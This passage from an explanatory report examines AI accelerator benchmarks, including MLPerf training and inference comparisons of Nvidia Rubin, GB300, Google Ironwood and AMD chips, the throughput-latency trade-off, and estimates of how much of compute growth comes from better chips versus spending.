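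Models also reach the quality target early in training. In the Llama 3.1 405B test, the target is a log perplexity of 5.6, which means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 270. An earlier test with a GPT-3 model had a target of 2.69, or about 1 in 15. MLCommons notes that entrants used several 4-bit methods in version 6.0 and that all had to meet the accuracy threshold. But an MLPerf result can't rule out the problems that earlier experiments found with 4-bit training, such as a widening gap in loss or a sudden breakdown, because those appeared only after hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

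### Why the number of chips matters

The fastest time in a round often comes from the largest system. In November 2025, Nvidia reported a time of 10 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 5,120 Blackwell chips. By June 2026, Nvidia's record was 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips. The time fell by 29%, but total chip time (chips multiplied by minutes) rose by 13%, so each chip did less work per minute.

Adding chips brings diminishing returns because the chips spend more time exchanging data, and because larger systems usually process larger batches, from which a model learns less per token. CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast, though CoreWeave called the scaling "near-linear". Small models benefit less from added chips. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model (one that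 anyone can download), took 96 minutes on 8 B200s at the cloud company Lambda and 27 minutes on 64 at CoreWeave, a 3.6-fold speedup from eight times as many chips.

Comparisons between generations are therefore most reliable when both systems have the same number of chips.

### Rubin's first results

Rubin results first appeared in MLPerf Training version 6.1, which MLCommons released on November 16, 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300, using equal numbers of chips in all seven tests.

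| Test | What the chips do | Chips | Rubin's speed per chip, relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Train a large mixture-of-experts language model | 1,024 | 2 times |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Train a small mixture-of-experts language model | 64 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Train a small ordinary language model | 72 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tune a language model through a small set of added parameters | 72 | 1.5 times |
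| FLUX.1 | Train an image generator | 72 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Improve a language model by reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 times |
| DLRMv4 | Train a system that recommends products or content | 128 | 1.4 times |

Nvidia's headline figure, "up to 2x", refers to the DeepSeek-V3 result in the first row. The median gain is 1.5 times. Each training time can be off by about 5%, so the ratio of two training times can be off by about 10%. The six lower gains are therefore all compatible with a single gain of 1.5 times, but the DeepSeek-V3 gain is clearly higher. An AI-generated summary on Nvidia's page gives DeepSeek-V3 training times of 4.14 minutes for Rubin and 8.03 minutes for the GB300, which are consistent with the table and with Koparkar's figure of "about four" minutes for Rubin.

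DeepSeek-V3 is also the test most like frontier training. It is the largest model in the suite and has a mixture-of-experts design. According to MLCommons, all the major generative models of the past two years have used that design or a similar one. A frontier developer could reasonably give this test more weight than the other six. It was the only comparison that used more than two racks, so newer network hardware between racks may have contributed to Rubin's gain, along with the chip itself. When Nvidia increased the number of Rubin chips from 256 to 1,024, the training time fell from 16 minutes to about 4, which is 97% of a perfect fourfold gain.

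The six other gains are close to the 1.6-fold rise in 16-bit peak performance between the two chips and well below the 2.3-fold rise at 4 bits. Rubin also has a higher maximum power draw, at least 1,800 watts compared with 1,400 for the other chip. If both chips ran at maximum power, a 1.5-fold gain in speed would mean at most 17% more speed per watt, and the twofold gain on DeepSeek-V3 would mean at most 56% more.

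Nvidia compared Rubin with Blackwell, not Blackwell Ultra, when it projected that Rubin would train a large model with a quarter as many chips. If the GB300 trains 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, in line with its higher 4-bit rate, Rubin would be about three times as fast as the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3, and a developer would need a third as many chips. Better software may close some of the gap between this estimate and Nvidia's projection. Nvidia has since rerun three of the smaller tests on Rubin with newer software and reports shorter times, but MLCommons has not verified those times.

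Rubin had the fastest time in six of the seven tests. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, where Nvidia was faster with 10,240 GB300s than with 1,024 Rubin chips. A large installation of older chips can therefore train a model faster than a small installation of newer ones.

### Google and AMD

Google (2026) published ten results in version 6.1, some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and some on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. The most informative result comes from the new reinforcement learning test, in which the model writes answers to coding problems, the system scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely until the model reaches a target accuracy. The same job must both run the model and train it. If these steps alternated, the training chips would sit idle while the others generated code. Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), a Chinese financial news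 report, says that Google ran both steps at once on 640 Ironwood chips, that the training chips were idle less than 3% of the time, and that the system reached the target in 18.02 minutes.

Nvidia took 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Rubin chips, or about 10,700 chip-minutes, compared with about 11,500 for Google. If both ran the test under the same rules, Ironwood came within about 8% of Rubin per chip, although the smaller system had an advantage because it loses less time to coordination. Rubin's lead over Nvidia's previous generation is therefore a poor guide to its lead over Google's chips.

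AMD's latest detailed figures are from version 6.0. AMD reported that its MI355X was 3.5 times as fast at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B as the MI300X had been a year earlier. This gain combines a newer chip, a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and a year of software work, so it can't be compared directly with Nvidia's figures for Rubin. AMD also described the MI355X as competitive with Nvidia's B200 on two language model tests. A year before, IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reported that AMD's MI325X had matched the H200, an improved H100, in fine-tuning. AMD has thus performed close to Nvidia on small jobs, but usually some months after Nvidia's chip came out.

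Version 6.0 was also the first in which AMD submitted training runs that spanned several servers. In the largest, Oracle (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.1 on 512 MI300X chips in 74.44 minutes. AMD says this matched Nvidia's largest entry, which is true of the number of chips, but Nvidia's 512 GB300s needed only 17.1 minutes. Much of this 4.4-fold difference is between hardware generations, since the MI300X dates from 2023 and the GB300 from 2025.

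### Selective entries and tuned software

Companies choose which chips and tests to enter, so they can leave out the ones where they would do badly. Google entered only the image-generation test in version 5.0 and only DeepSeek-V3 in version 6.0. Its statement on the DeepSeek-V3 entry mentions NVLink, so that entry apparently ran on Nvidia chips rather than TPUs. taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google held Ironwood back from this year's MLPerf tests of running models and entered an older TPU. Several of the largest training tests in version 6.0 had no entry from a rival to Nvidia, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark*, so winning them shows little about how competitors would have done.

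Selection is less of a problem when comparing Nvidia's generations, since Nvidia has entered every test in both of this year's rounds. Google also filled one of the largest gaps by entering Ironwood in version 6.1. But Amazon and Huawei, which both make AI chips, were not among the 24 organisations in version 6.0, so outsiders have to judge their chips mostly by peak rates and the companies' own reports.

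Entrants also tune their software to the tests, sometimes for months, so a customer with a different model may not get the same speed. Other companies can use the published code to repeat the results on the same models, but they can't infer from this that a different model would run as well. AMD provides a step-by-step guide to rerunning its entries, and ten of its partners submitted their own results, which came within 6% of AMD's on the two language model tests. The code may also need changes to run on a different system. Krai had to rework Nvidia's published code for a British supercomputer that lacked some of the software Nvidia relied on.

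This objection matters less for frontier developers, who tune their own software heavily for runs that last months. Tuning may also make a new generation look worse than it is, because the older generation's software has had longer to improve. Nvidia's engineers had spent more than a year improving the GB300's software by the time Rubin entered its first round, so Rubin's lead could grow as its software matures.

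## How the speed and cost of running models are measured

Inference speed depends on how the operator balances answering each user quickly against serving many users at once. StorageReview reported that 288 GB300s running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens per second, or about 8,700 per chip, in version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference, the MLCommons test of running models. In a test of AI agents that Nvidia (2026) reported in November, the GB300 produced only 46 tokens per second per chip, because the model was larger and each agent needed a fast reply.

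### Latency, speed per user and throughput

Three measures describe most of what a user or an operator notices.

- Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. The model reads the prompt during this time, so the delay grows with the length of the prompt and with any queue.
- Tokens per second per user, which benchmark charts call interactivity, is how fast the rest of the answer arrives.
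- Total throughput is the number of tokens the system produces per second for all users together. Testers often divide it by the number of chips, the power or the price.

A model that produces its first token after 2 seconds and then 50 tokens per second takes 12 seconds to write a 500-token answer. A person reading the answer would hardly notice if it arrived at 100 tokens per second, because people read far more slowly than that. An AI agent would benefit, because it works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and checking the result, and each step has to wait for the one before. A hundred such answers in a row take 20 minutes at 50 tokens per second and less than 12 minutes at 100.

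The trade-off between the last two measures is usually drawn as a curve, with speed per user on the horizontal axis and total throughput on the vertical axis. Each point represents a test run with a set number of simultaneous users. A run with one user lies at the bottom right, where speed per user is highest but total throughput is low. As the operator adds users, the points move up and to the left. Throughput rises at first almost in proportion to the number of users, because the chips read the model's parameters once for the whole batch. Eventually throughput levels off, as MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* explains, and adding more users only slows everyone down.

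This chart omits time to first token, which an operator can lengthen to improve throughput and speed per user. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that some chips combined high throughput with a decent speed per user only when users waited much longer for the first token. They expect most commercial services for agents to return the first token within a set limit for nine out of ten requests, with that limit falling somewhere between 0.2 and 5 seconds.

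### How a chip can be both 2 and 11 times as fast

Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as an old one in every respect. To write one token for each user, the old chip spends 18 milliseconds reading the model's parameters, plus 0.1 milliseconds per user on that user's cache and arithmetic. The new chip takes 9 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds per user.

If every user must get 50 tokens per second, each round of tokens can take at most 20 milliseconds. After reading the parameters, the old chip has 2 milliseconds left, enough for 20 users, so it produces 1,000 tokens per second. The new chip has 11 milliseconds left, enough for 220 users and 11,000 tokens per second. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds.

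| Speed each user must get (tokens per second) | Old chip's throughput | New chip's throughput | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,100 | 19,100 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 6,400 | 16,400 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 2,800 | 12,800 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 11 |
| 60 | out of reach | about 9,200 | none |

The ratio grows because the old chip can't give even a single user more than about 55 tokens per second. Close to that limit it can serve very few users at once, so almost any newer chip looks many times better. A company that summarises documents overnight would get about twice the output from the new chip, while one that runs fast coding agents would get 11 times as much.

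The cost per token also depends on how fast the system generates tokens for each user. The cost of a million tokens is the system's hourly cost divided by its hourly output in millions of tokens. If the old chip rents for $3 an hour and the new one for $6, a million tokens cost about 9 cents on either chip at 5 tokens per second per user. At 50 tokens per second per user, they cost 83 cents on the old chip and 15 cents on the new one.

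### Four public tests

Four public tests supply most of the figures that chipmakers quote for inference.

| Test | Workload | What it reports | Who runs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference 6.1 | Fixed sets of inputs for language, image, video and other models | Throughput at a set accuracy, often with limits on waiting time | Chipmakers and their partners, on their own systems | The entrants |
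| MLPerf Endpoints 1.0 | Recorded agent sessions in coding and business tasks | Throughput at different speeds per user | Chipmakers and their partners | The entrants |
| AA-AgentPerf | Recorded coding sessions with an average of 27,000 input tokens per request | Throughput at different speeds per user, divided by power, chips or rental price | Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and services | Not stated in its published method |
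| InferenceX, AgentX scenario | 393 recorded coding sessions with a median of 142,000 input tokens per request | Output per chip and per dollar at different speeds per user | SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | SemiAnalysis, which spent over $3 million on the dataset |

MLPerf Inference has rules on divisions, availability and peer review much like those of MLPerf Training. Version 6.1 came out on September 16, 2026, with results from a record 30 organisations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Its language tests come in several scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system receives all the questions at once and only throughput counts. In the server scenario, questions arrive at irregular times and answers must meet limits on delay. The 288 GB300s that produced 2.49 million tokens per second offline produced 1.56 million in the server scenario, 38% less. Nvidia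 reports that MLCommons has also added an interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1, with a minimum speed per user five times that of the server scenario. Each scenario gives one point on the curve. The release contains no prices or energy figures, so a cost per token based on these results is the seller's own calculation.

MLPerf Endpoints (MLCommons, 2026) can test any running model with many different numbers of users. A small program sends the model requests over a network, as a customer would. The charts show steps between the measured points instead of a smooth line, which could suggest a speed that no one had reached. Entrants can submit results at any time, rather than twice a year.

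SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis both replay recorded agent sessions, but they define throughput differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts both input and output tokens, including input that is already cached. SemiAnalysis' benchmark, AgentX, counts only output tokens per chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the median AgentX request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, so including the input would raise the reported throughput roughly 300-fold. AA-AgentPerf measures the power drawn by the accelerators and their memory, but not by the rest of the server or the cooling.

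Long sessions make memory capacity more important because the system keeps each agent's cache between steps. Quilici and colleagues compared servers with B200 chips and B300 chips, which have about 50% more memory. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the B300 server could hold caches for 43 million tokens and the B200 server for 22 million. Cache capacity nearly doubled because the parameters take up the same space on both servers, leaving the extra memory for caches. With 384 simultaneous agents on the B300 server, 91% of the input was already in the chips' memory. With 196 agents on the B200 server, only 73% was, and the server had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory. Even so, throughput per dollar was about equal for the two generations over much of the curve, and the B300 was better at the high-throughput end.

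A fast system can also produce wrong answers. AgentX replaces the text of its recorded sessions with artificial tokens to protect the privacy of the people who recorded them. The replay therefore can't show whether an agent solved its task, so SemiAnalysis checks accuracy separately. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, that put cached data in the wrong place. With the fault, the model found a hidden fact in a 127,500-token text in only 2 of 128 attempts, compared with all 128 after the repair. The faulty version would still have scored as fast on a test of throughput alone. MLPerf Endpoints compares the agents' tool calls with reference answers and separately tests whether the model can still fix software bugs.

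### Blackwell Ultra against Hopper

The GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, according to Nvidia, which took the figure from AA-AgentPerf's first results in June 2026. At the time, the test counted how many agents a system could serve while meeting one of three sets of requirements. In the easiest set, three quarters of requests had to receive at least 30 tokens per second, and 95% had to receive a first token within 10 seconds. For this set, Nvidia's table lists 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a ratio of 24. Per chip, it lists 57.5 agents for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41.

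In MLPerf Inference 5.1, the year before, Nvidia had reported throughput per chip only about five times that of Hopper systems on DeepSeek-R1. The agent test was harder on the older chip because it used much longer prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has more than twice as many parameters as R1. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 has too little memory to serve many users with this model, but that with few users it was competitive with the B200 in performance per dollar. A buyer with light traffic could therefore reasonably keep the older chip, even though the newer generation can serve 20 times as many agents per megawatt under heavier loads.

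### Rubin against Blackwell Ultra

Rubin entered MLPerf Inference in version 6.1 as a preview system. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 Rubin chips was 95% faster than the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives a headline figure of "up to 3.7x" for the same round. Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* points out that the lead was smaller in some tests. Part of the lead comes from higher power. Nvidia's chart for the round lists 2,300 watts per Rubin chip and 1,400 per GB300. If the 95% gain is per chip and both chips ran at these limits, Rubin did only about 19% more work per watt on DeepSeek-R1.

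For agents, Nvidia claims more than 10 times the throughput per watt. It bases this on one pair of runs in MLPerf Endpoints with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Both systems had to generate an average of at least 50 tokens per second for each agent.

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
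| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token (slowest tenth of requests) | over 4.7 seconds | over 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |

Rubin's advantage is 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per chip. The GB300s handled one request per chip, while each Rubin chip handled 32. This put the GB300 near the bottom right of its curve, like the old chip in the example above at 50 tokens per second. The DeepSeek-R1 comparison used a point where the GB300 could serve large batches, and the gain was about twofold. Both claims can be correct because they describe different models and different parts of the curve.

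The choice of runs may have widened the gap. The GB300's result is for 56.2 tokens per second per user, well above the required 50, and throughput changes quickly with speed in this range. In the example, lowering the required speed from 54 to 50 would more than triple the old chip's throughput. A GB300 run tuned to just above 50 would probably have served more agents, though nobody outside Nvidia can tell from these two runs how many more. The Rubin result is also still unverified.

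Nvidia's other agent tests suggest that the gain is large but not always tenfold. An AI-generated summary on Nvidia's page puts it at 5 to 10 times the throughput per kilowatt across Kimi K3 and two smaller models. Koparkar says Rubin also leads in AgentX and AA-AgentPerf, which Nvidia does not run. Nvidia's earlier projection that Rubin would run models at a tenth of Blackwell's cost is therefore plausible for fast agents on very large models. The DeepSeek-R1 result does not support applying that projection to slower work in large batches.

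### Faster scores on the same chips

New software can raise a chip's score as much as a new generation does. Between versions 5.1 and 6.0 of MLPerf Inference, about six months apart, Nvidia raised the GB300's throughput in the DeepSeek-R1 server scenario by up to 2.7 times on the same hardware, as taekim reported. That maximum gain is larger than Rubin's 95% lead over the GB300. Producing more tokens for the same money cuts the cost of each token by up to 63%. Nvidia reports further gains of up to 1.6 times from software in version 6.1. Both figures are maximums and may come from different tests, so multiplying them would overstate the progress.

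Rißka reports a smaller gain of up to 36% for Intel's graphics chips between versions 6.0 and 6.1. Sometimes software matters more than hardware. In version 6.0, the software company Red Hat entered a B200 system that beat the best B300 entry by 50% in one scenario with a model that processes images and text.

Many of these gains come from removing waits rather than from speeding up the arithmetic. One change made SGLang alternate between reading new prompts and writing answers, so that long prompts could no longer hold up the writing. Output on an AgentX workload rose 141%, but the median time to first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which an operator who measured only output would miss. Another change let SGLang reuse the same compiled code for prompts of different lengths, which raised output by 27% and cut the average time to first token by 36%.

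Rankings can therefore change within weeks. According to Quilici and colleagues, AMD's MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro until August 21, 2026, when both ran certain common software. Then Nvidia and a start-up called Inferact improved the B200's software, and the B200 moved ahead. On another model, Qwen3.5, Nvidia's lead over AMD was more than 20-fold at 90 tokens per second per user. Both ran SGLang, which AMD had barely tuned for that model, so the ratio reflects the software at least as much as the chips. With AMD's own software, ATOM, its chips did much better on some other models and beat the GB300 in performance per dollar over part of the range.

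### Who shapes the tests and who stays out

In *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, a short analysis on a news site, Callahan (2026) says that Nvidia helped develop AA-AgentPerf, though Nvidia says Artificial Analysis created it. Callahan argues that a test based on agents per megawatt favours systems with a lot of memory and bandwidth, such as Nvidia's racks, and so steers buyers towards them. In the first results, Nvidia's GB300 served about 26 times as many agents per megawatt as AMD's MI355X, but Artificial Analysis assembled the AMD system itself, so AMD's engineers may not have tuned it.

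These are good reasons to distrust the size of Nvidia's lead over AMD in that test, but they matter less for comparisons between Nvidia's own generations. Artificial Analysis also limits tuning to the test by keeping the full set of sessions private and giving participants only 500 samples. Since June it has used a whole curve instead of fixed speed limits, which makes it harder to pick a favorable threshold.

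Chipmakers are also involved in the other tests. Nvidia is helping to develop MLPerf Endpoints, as StorageReview reports, and AMD, Google and Intel took part in its first demonstration. Quilici and colleagues thank dozens of engineers at both AMD and Nvidia for their work on AgentX. This shared involvement offers some protection, since rivals can object to rules that favour one of them. AgentX's code and data are also public, so a company that doubts a result can rerun the test.

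Companies also choose what to enter in MLPerf Inference. Google did not enter any TPU in version 5.1. In version 6.0, AMD submitted no result for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced language model in the suite, but said it would submit one later. It did so in version 6.1 and had the highest total throughput, but it used 512 MI355X chips, while Nvidia's largest entry used 288 GB300s. AMD did not enter its newer MI400 series, so that round has no comparison between Rubin and its AMD competitors.

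SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis can fill some of these gaps by testing chips that the makers haven't entered, if the testers can get access to them. AgentX started in August 2026 with nine types of chip from Nvidia and AMD, and SemiAnalysis planned to add Google's TPUs and AMD's MI455X later that year.

### A checklist for speed claims

- How fast was each user's answer, and how long was the wait for the first token? Both systems should meet the same limits.
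- Does the gain refer to a chip, a rack, a watt or a dollar? If it refers to a watt, does the power include the whole system?
- Did both systems run the same model, with the same number format and prompts of similar length?
- Do the token counts include input, and does that input include tokens from the cache?
- How many chips did each system have, and how many users did each chip serve?
- How recent was the software on each side, and who tuned it?
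- Has anyone other than the seller verified both results?
- If the claim says "up to", what were the gains in the other tests?

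## How much of the growth in computing comes from better chips

Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in the compute used to train frontier models since 2018. Developers achieved the rest by using more chips and training for longer. The long-run share is similar when measured in money, but it varies with the timing of new generations. From early 2024 to the end of 2025, as buyers moved from Hopper to Blackwell, better chips accounted for almost half of the growth in computing power sold.

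### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The compute used in a training run depends on the peak speed of each chip, the number of chips, the length of the run and utilisation. Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three grew for frontier models released since 2018.

| Cause | Growth per year | Middle 80% of estimates | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
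| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65 times | | 1.294 | 100% |

The three growth rates multiply, so each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If compute rose eightfold because all three causes doubled, each would have contributed a third. The logarithm for faster chips is 0.344 out of a total of 1.294, or 27%. Over four years, these rates would make each chip 4 times as fast, the number of chips 8 times as large and the runs 5.5 times as long, for about 177 times as much compute.

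Epoch AI studied 63 models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release and were not fine-tuned from an existing model. For each chip, it used the peak rate in the number format that the developer trained with. If the format was unknown, it assumed 16-bit arithmetic, on tensor cores if the chip had them. The 1.41 figure therefore includes gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, as well as from larger and better-made chips.

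The data have gaps because few developers publish all three numbers. Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.65 times a year, but total training compute grew 4.17 times a year, and Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data. Epoch AI also left out utilisation because only 22 models had estimates of it. Utilisation seemed to rise about 1.1 times a year, which would account for 7% of the growth. The results also depend somewhat on which models and years are included. Among the five largest models at each point, more chips accounted for 48% of the growth. With 2017 as the starting year, chip speed grew 1.6 times a year, which would raise its share to about a third if the other two rates stayed the same.

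Chip speed also rises in steps, when developers move to a new generation, so the average rate doesn't reliably predict growth in any single year.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster, by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. If chip speed still grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, it would account for 21% of this growth. If developers always used Nvidia's best chip, whose 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 1.62 a year by the MIT estimate, the share would be 30%.

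### What a dollar of chips buys

A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much adds nothing for a developer with a fixed budget. Price-performance, the computing performance that one dollar of spending on chips buys, takes this into account. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI found that it has grown 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The formula for each quarter is:

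price-performance = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Both sums cover 24 types of chip, and each type counts in proportion to the money spent on it. For example, in the last quarter of 2024 buyers spent $19.6 billion on the H100 and H200, and $7.7 billion on the GB200. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the older chips scored 0.90 and the GB200 scored 1.72. The average weighted by spending is 1.13, which is 26% higher than if buyers had spent all the money on the older chips, even though neither group had become cheaper.

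Price-performance therefore improves mostly when buyers switch generations. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's data, shows the switch.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share for H100 and H200 | Share for Blackwell | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
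| 2023, fourth | 15.5 | 86% | 0% | 0.9 |
| 2024, third | 32.4 | 71% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2024, fourth | 38.5 | 51% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 2025, first | 42.0 | 21% | 47% | 1.6 |
| 2025, second | 42.9 | 14% | 60% | 2.0 |
| 2025, third | 50.9 | 7% | 72% | 2.3 |
| 2025, fourth | 60.1 | 1% | 79% | 2.3 |

From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so buyers got 40 times as much computing power. Measured on a logarithmic scale, performance per dollar contributed 25% of that growth. It did not improve during 2023, when all the growth came from a quadrupling of spending. From the first quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, it contributed 48%.

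Training costs lead to a similar long-run figure. They have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while training compute has grown by a factor of 5. If the two trends cover similar models, a dollar bought 1.43 times as much training compute each year as it did the year before, which would account for 22% of the growth in compute.

Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with an older chip, the P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. The performance figure uses the GB300's TPP at 4 bits, where it is highest. On 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is 118 times as fast as the P100, and a dollar buys about 21 times as much performance.

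The number format can reverse a ranking. The GB300 scores 2.33 per dollar and the GB200 scores 1.76, but the GB300's TPP is a third lower at 16 bits than at 4 bits. At 16 bits, the GB300 would score about 1.55, so a developer who can't use 4-bit arithmetic would get 12% less performance per dollar from it than from the older GB200.

Epoch AI warns that all these figures use peak rates, so real gains can differ. The prices cover the chips but not the servers and buildings around them. Epoch AI also uses a single price for most chips over their whole sales period, so it misses later discounts.

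Prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are not directly comparable with Nvidia's. Both companies design chips mainly for their own data centres, so instead of a market price, Epoch AI uses what they pay a manufacturing partner to supply them. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9, more than three times the GB200's score. But Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so its costs were about a quarter of its revenue. If the GB200 had a similar margin, it would score about 7 based on cost instead of price. Much of the TPU's apparent lead may therefore reflect Nvidia's profit rather than better engineering.

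### How fast a new generation spreads

Blackwell accounted for most of the world's spending on AI chips three quarters after its first large sales. The H100 and H200's share of spending fell from 71% to 1% in five quarters.

Rubin is now starting the same process. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, but it sold $20 billion worth in the following quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was 19% of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, close to the 20% it had forecast in August. Large cloud companies put Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

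Nvidia calls Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history. The company gave no shipment count or average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so outsiders can judge the claim only by revenue. In dollars, Rubin is well ahead of the GB200, on which buyers spent $7.7 billion in its first quarter, but Rubin started no faster as a share of sales. The GB200 made up about 25% of the Nvidia chip spending that Epoch AI counted for that quarter. The comparison is rough, because the Rubin figure covers whole systems and Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes network equipment. If Rubin follows Blackwell's path, it will make up about half of Nvidia's sales in early 2027.

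Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. On a logarithmic scale, better chips accounted for 28% of the increase and the larger number of chips for 72%. Broadcom had recently begun production shipments of the TPU 8i, the inference chip in Google's newest generation.

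The total computing power of chips sold each quarter, across all makers, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. At 2.5 times a year, about 60% of all computing power ever sold is less than a year old. A generation that dominates sales will therefore soon make up most of the computing power in use, even if every older chip keeps running.

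These sales figures are estimates, because most chipmakers don't publish shipments. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of two. The data also count chips on delivery, though buyers may install them later.

### Whether efficient chips reduce demand

If each chip does more work, buyers might need fewer chips. A similar argument about better training methods became popular in early 2025, after DeepSeek used such methods to train its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models.

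The argument may hold for spending but not for the amount of computing, because buyers can spend less and still do more computing when its price falls. If the price halves, buyers who use three times as much computing spend 50% more, while buyers who use one and a half times as much spend 25% less.

People who expect spending to rise often cite the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total consumption. Epoch AI also expects spending to rise but does not accept the paradox as a general law. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money. Epoch AI thinks the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other things, such as human labour, with AI when AI gets cheaper. AI's share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above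 one and falls if it is below one.

So far, spending has risen along with efficiency. From early 2023 to late 2025, performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold while spending grew 16-fold, and spending has kept growing since.

- Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026.
- Broadcom's revenue from AI chips rose 221% in a year, to $16.7 billion a quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.
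- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- Venture capital funding for AI passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and companies spend about 70% of such funding on computing, as Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors, according to Fortune (2026).

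Rental prices are better evidence, because rents for older chips should fall if newer ones are satisfying demand. Kress reported that H100 rental prices had risen 20% since the start of 2026, and A100 prices almost 15%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*. Nvidia has an interest in publicising strong demand, but it would struggle to hide falling rents from customers.

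The evidence shows that efficiency gains have not been large enough to shrink the market, but it doesn't prove that efficient chips caused the boom. Spending grew fastest in 2023, when performance per dollar barely changed, so customers must have had other reasons to buy, such as the success of ChatGPT.

Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of economic output in 2000, while computing became vastly cheaper. It then fell to about 0.6%, although chips kept improving. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since a person who owns one smartphone gains little from a second. It expects the AI market to avoid saturation if models can take over much of the work that people do, but not if they stay at the level of chatbots.

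Buyers could also run short of money while they still want more chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors.

### Power, memory and the length of training runs

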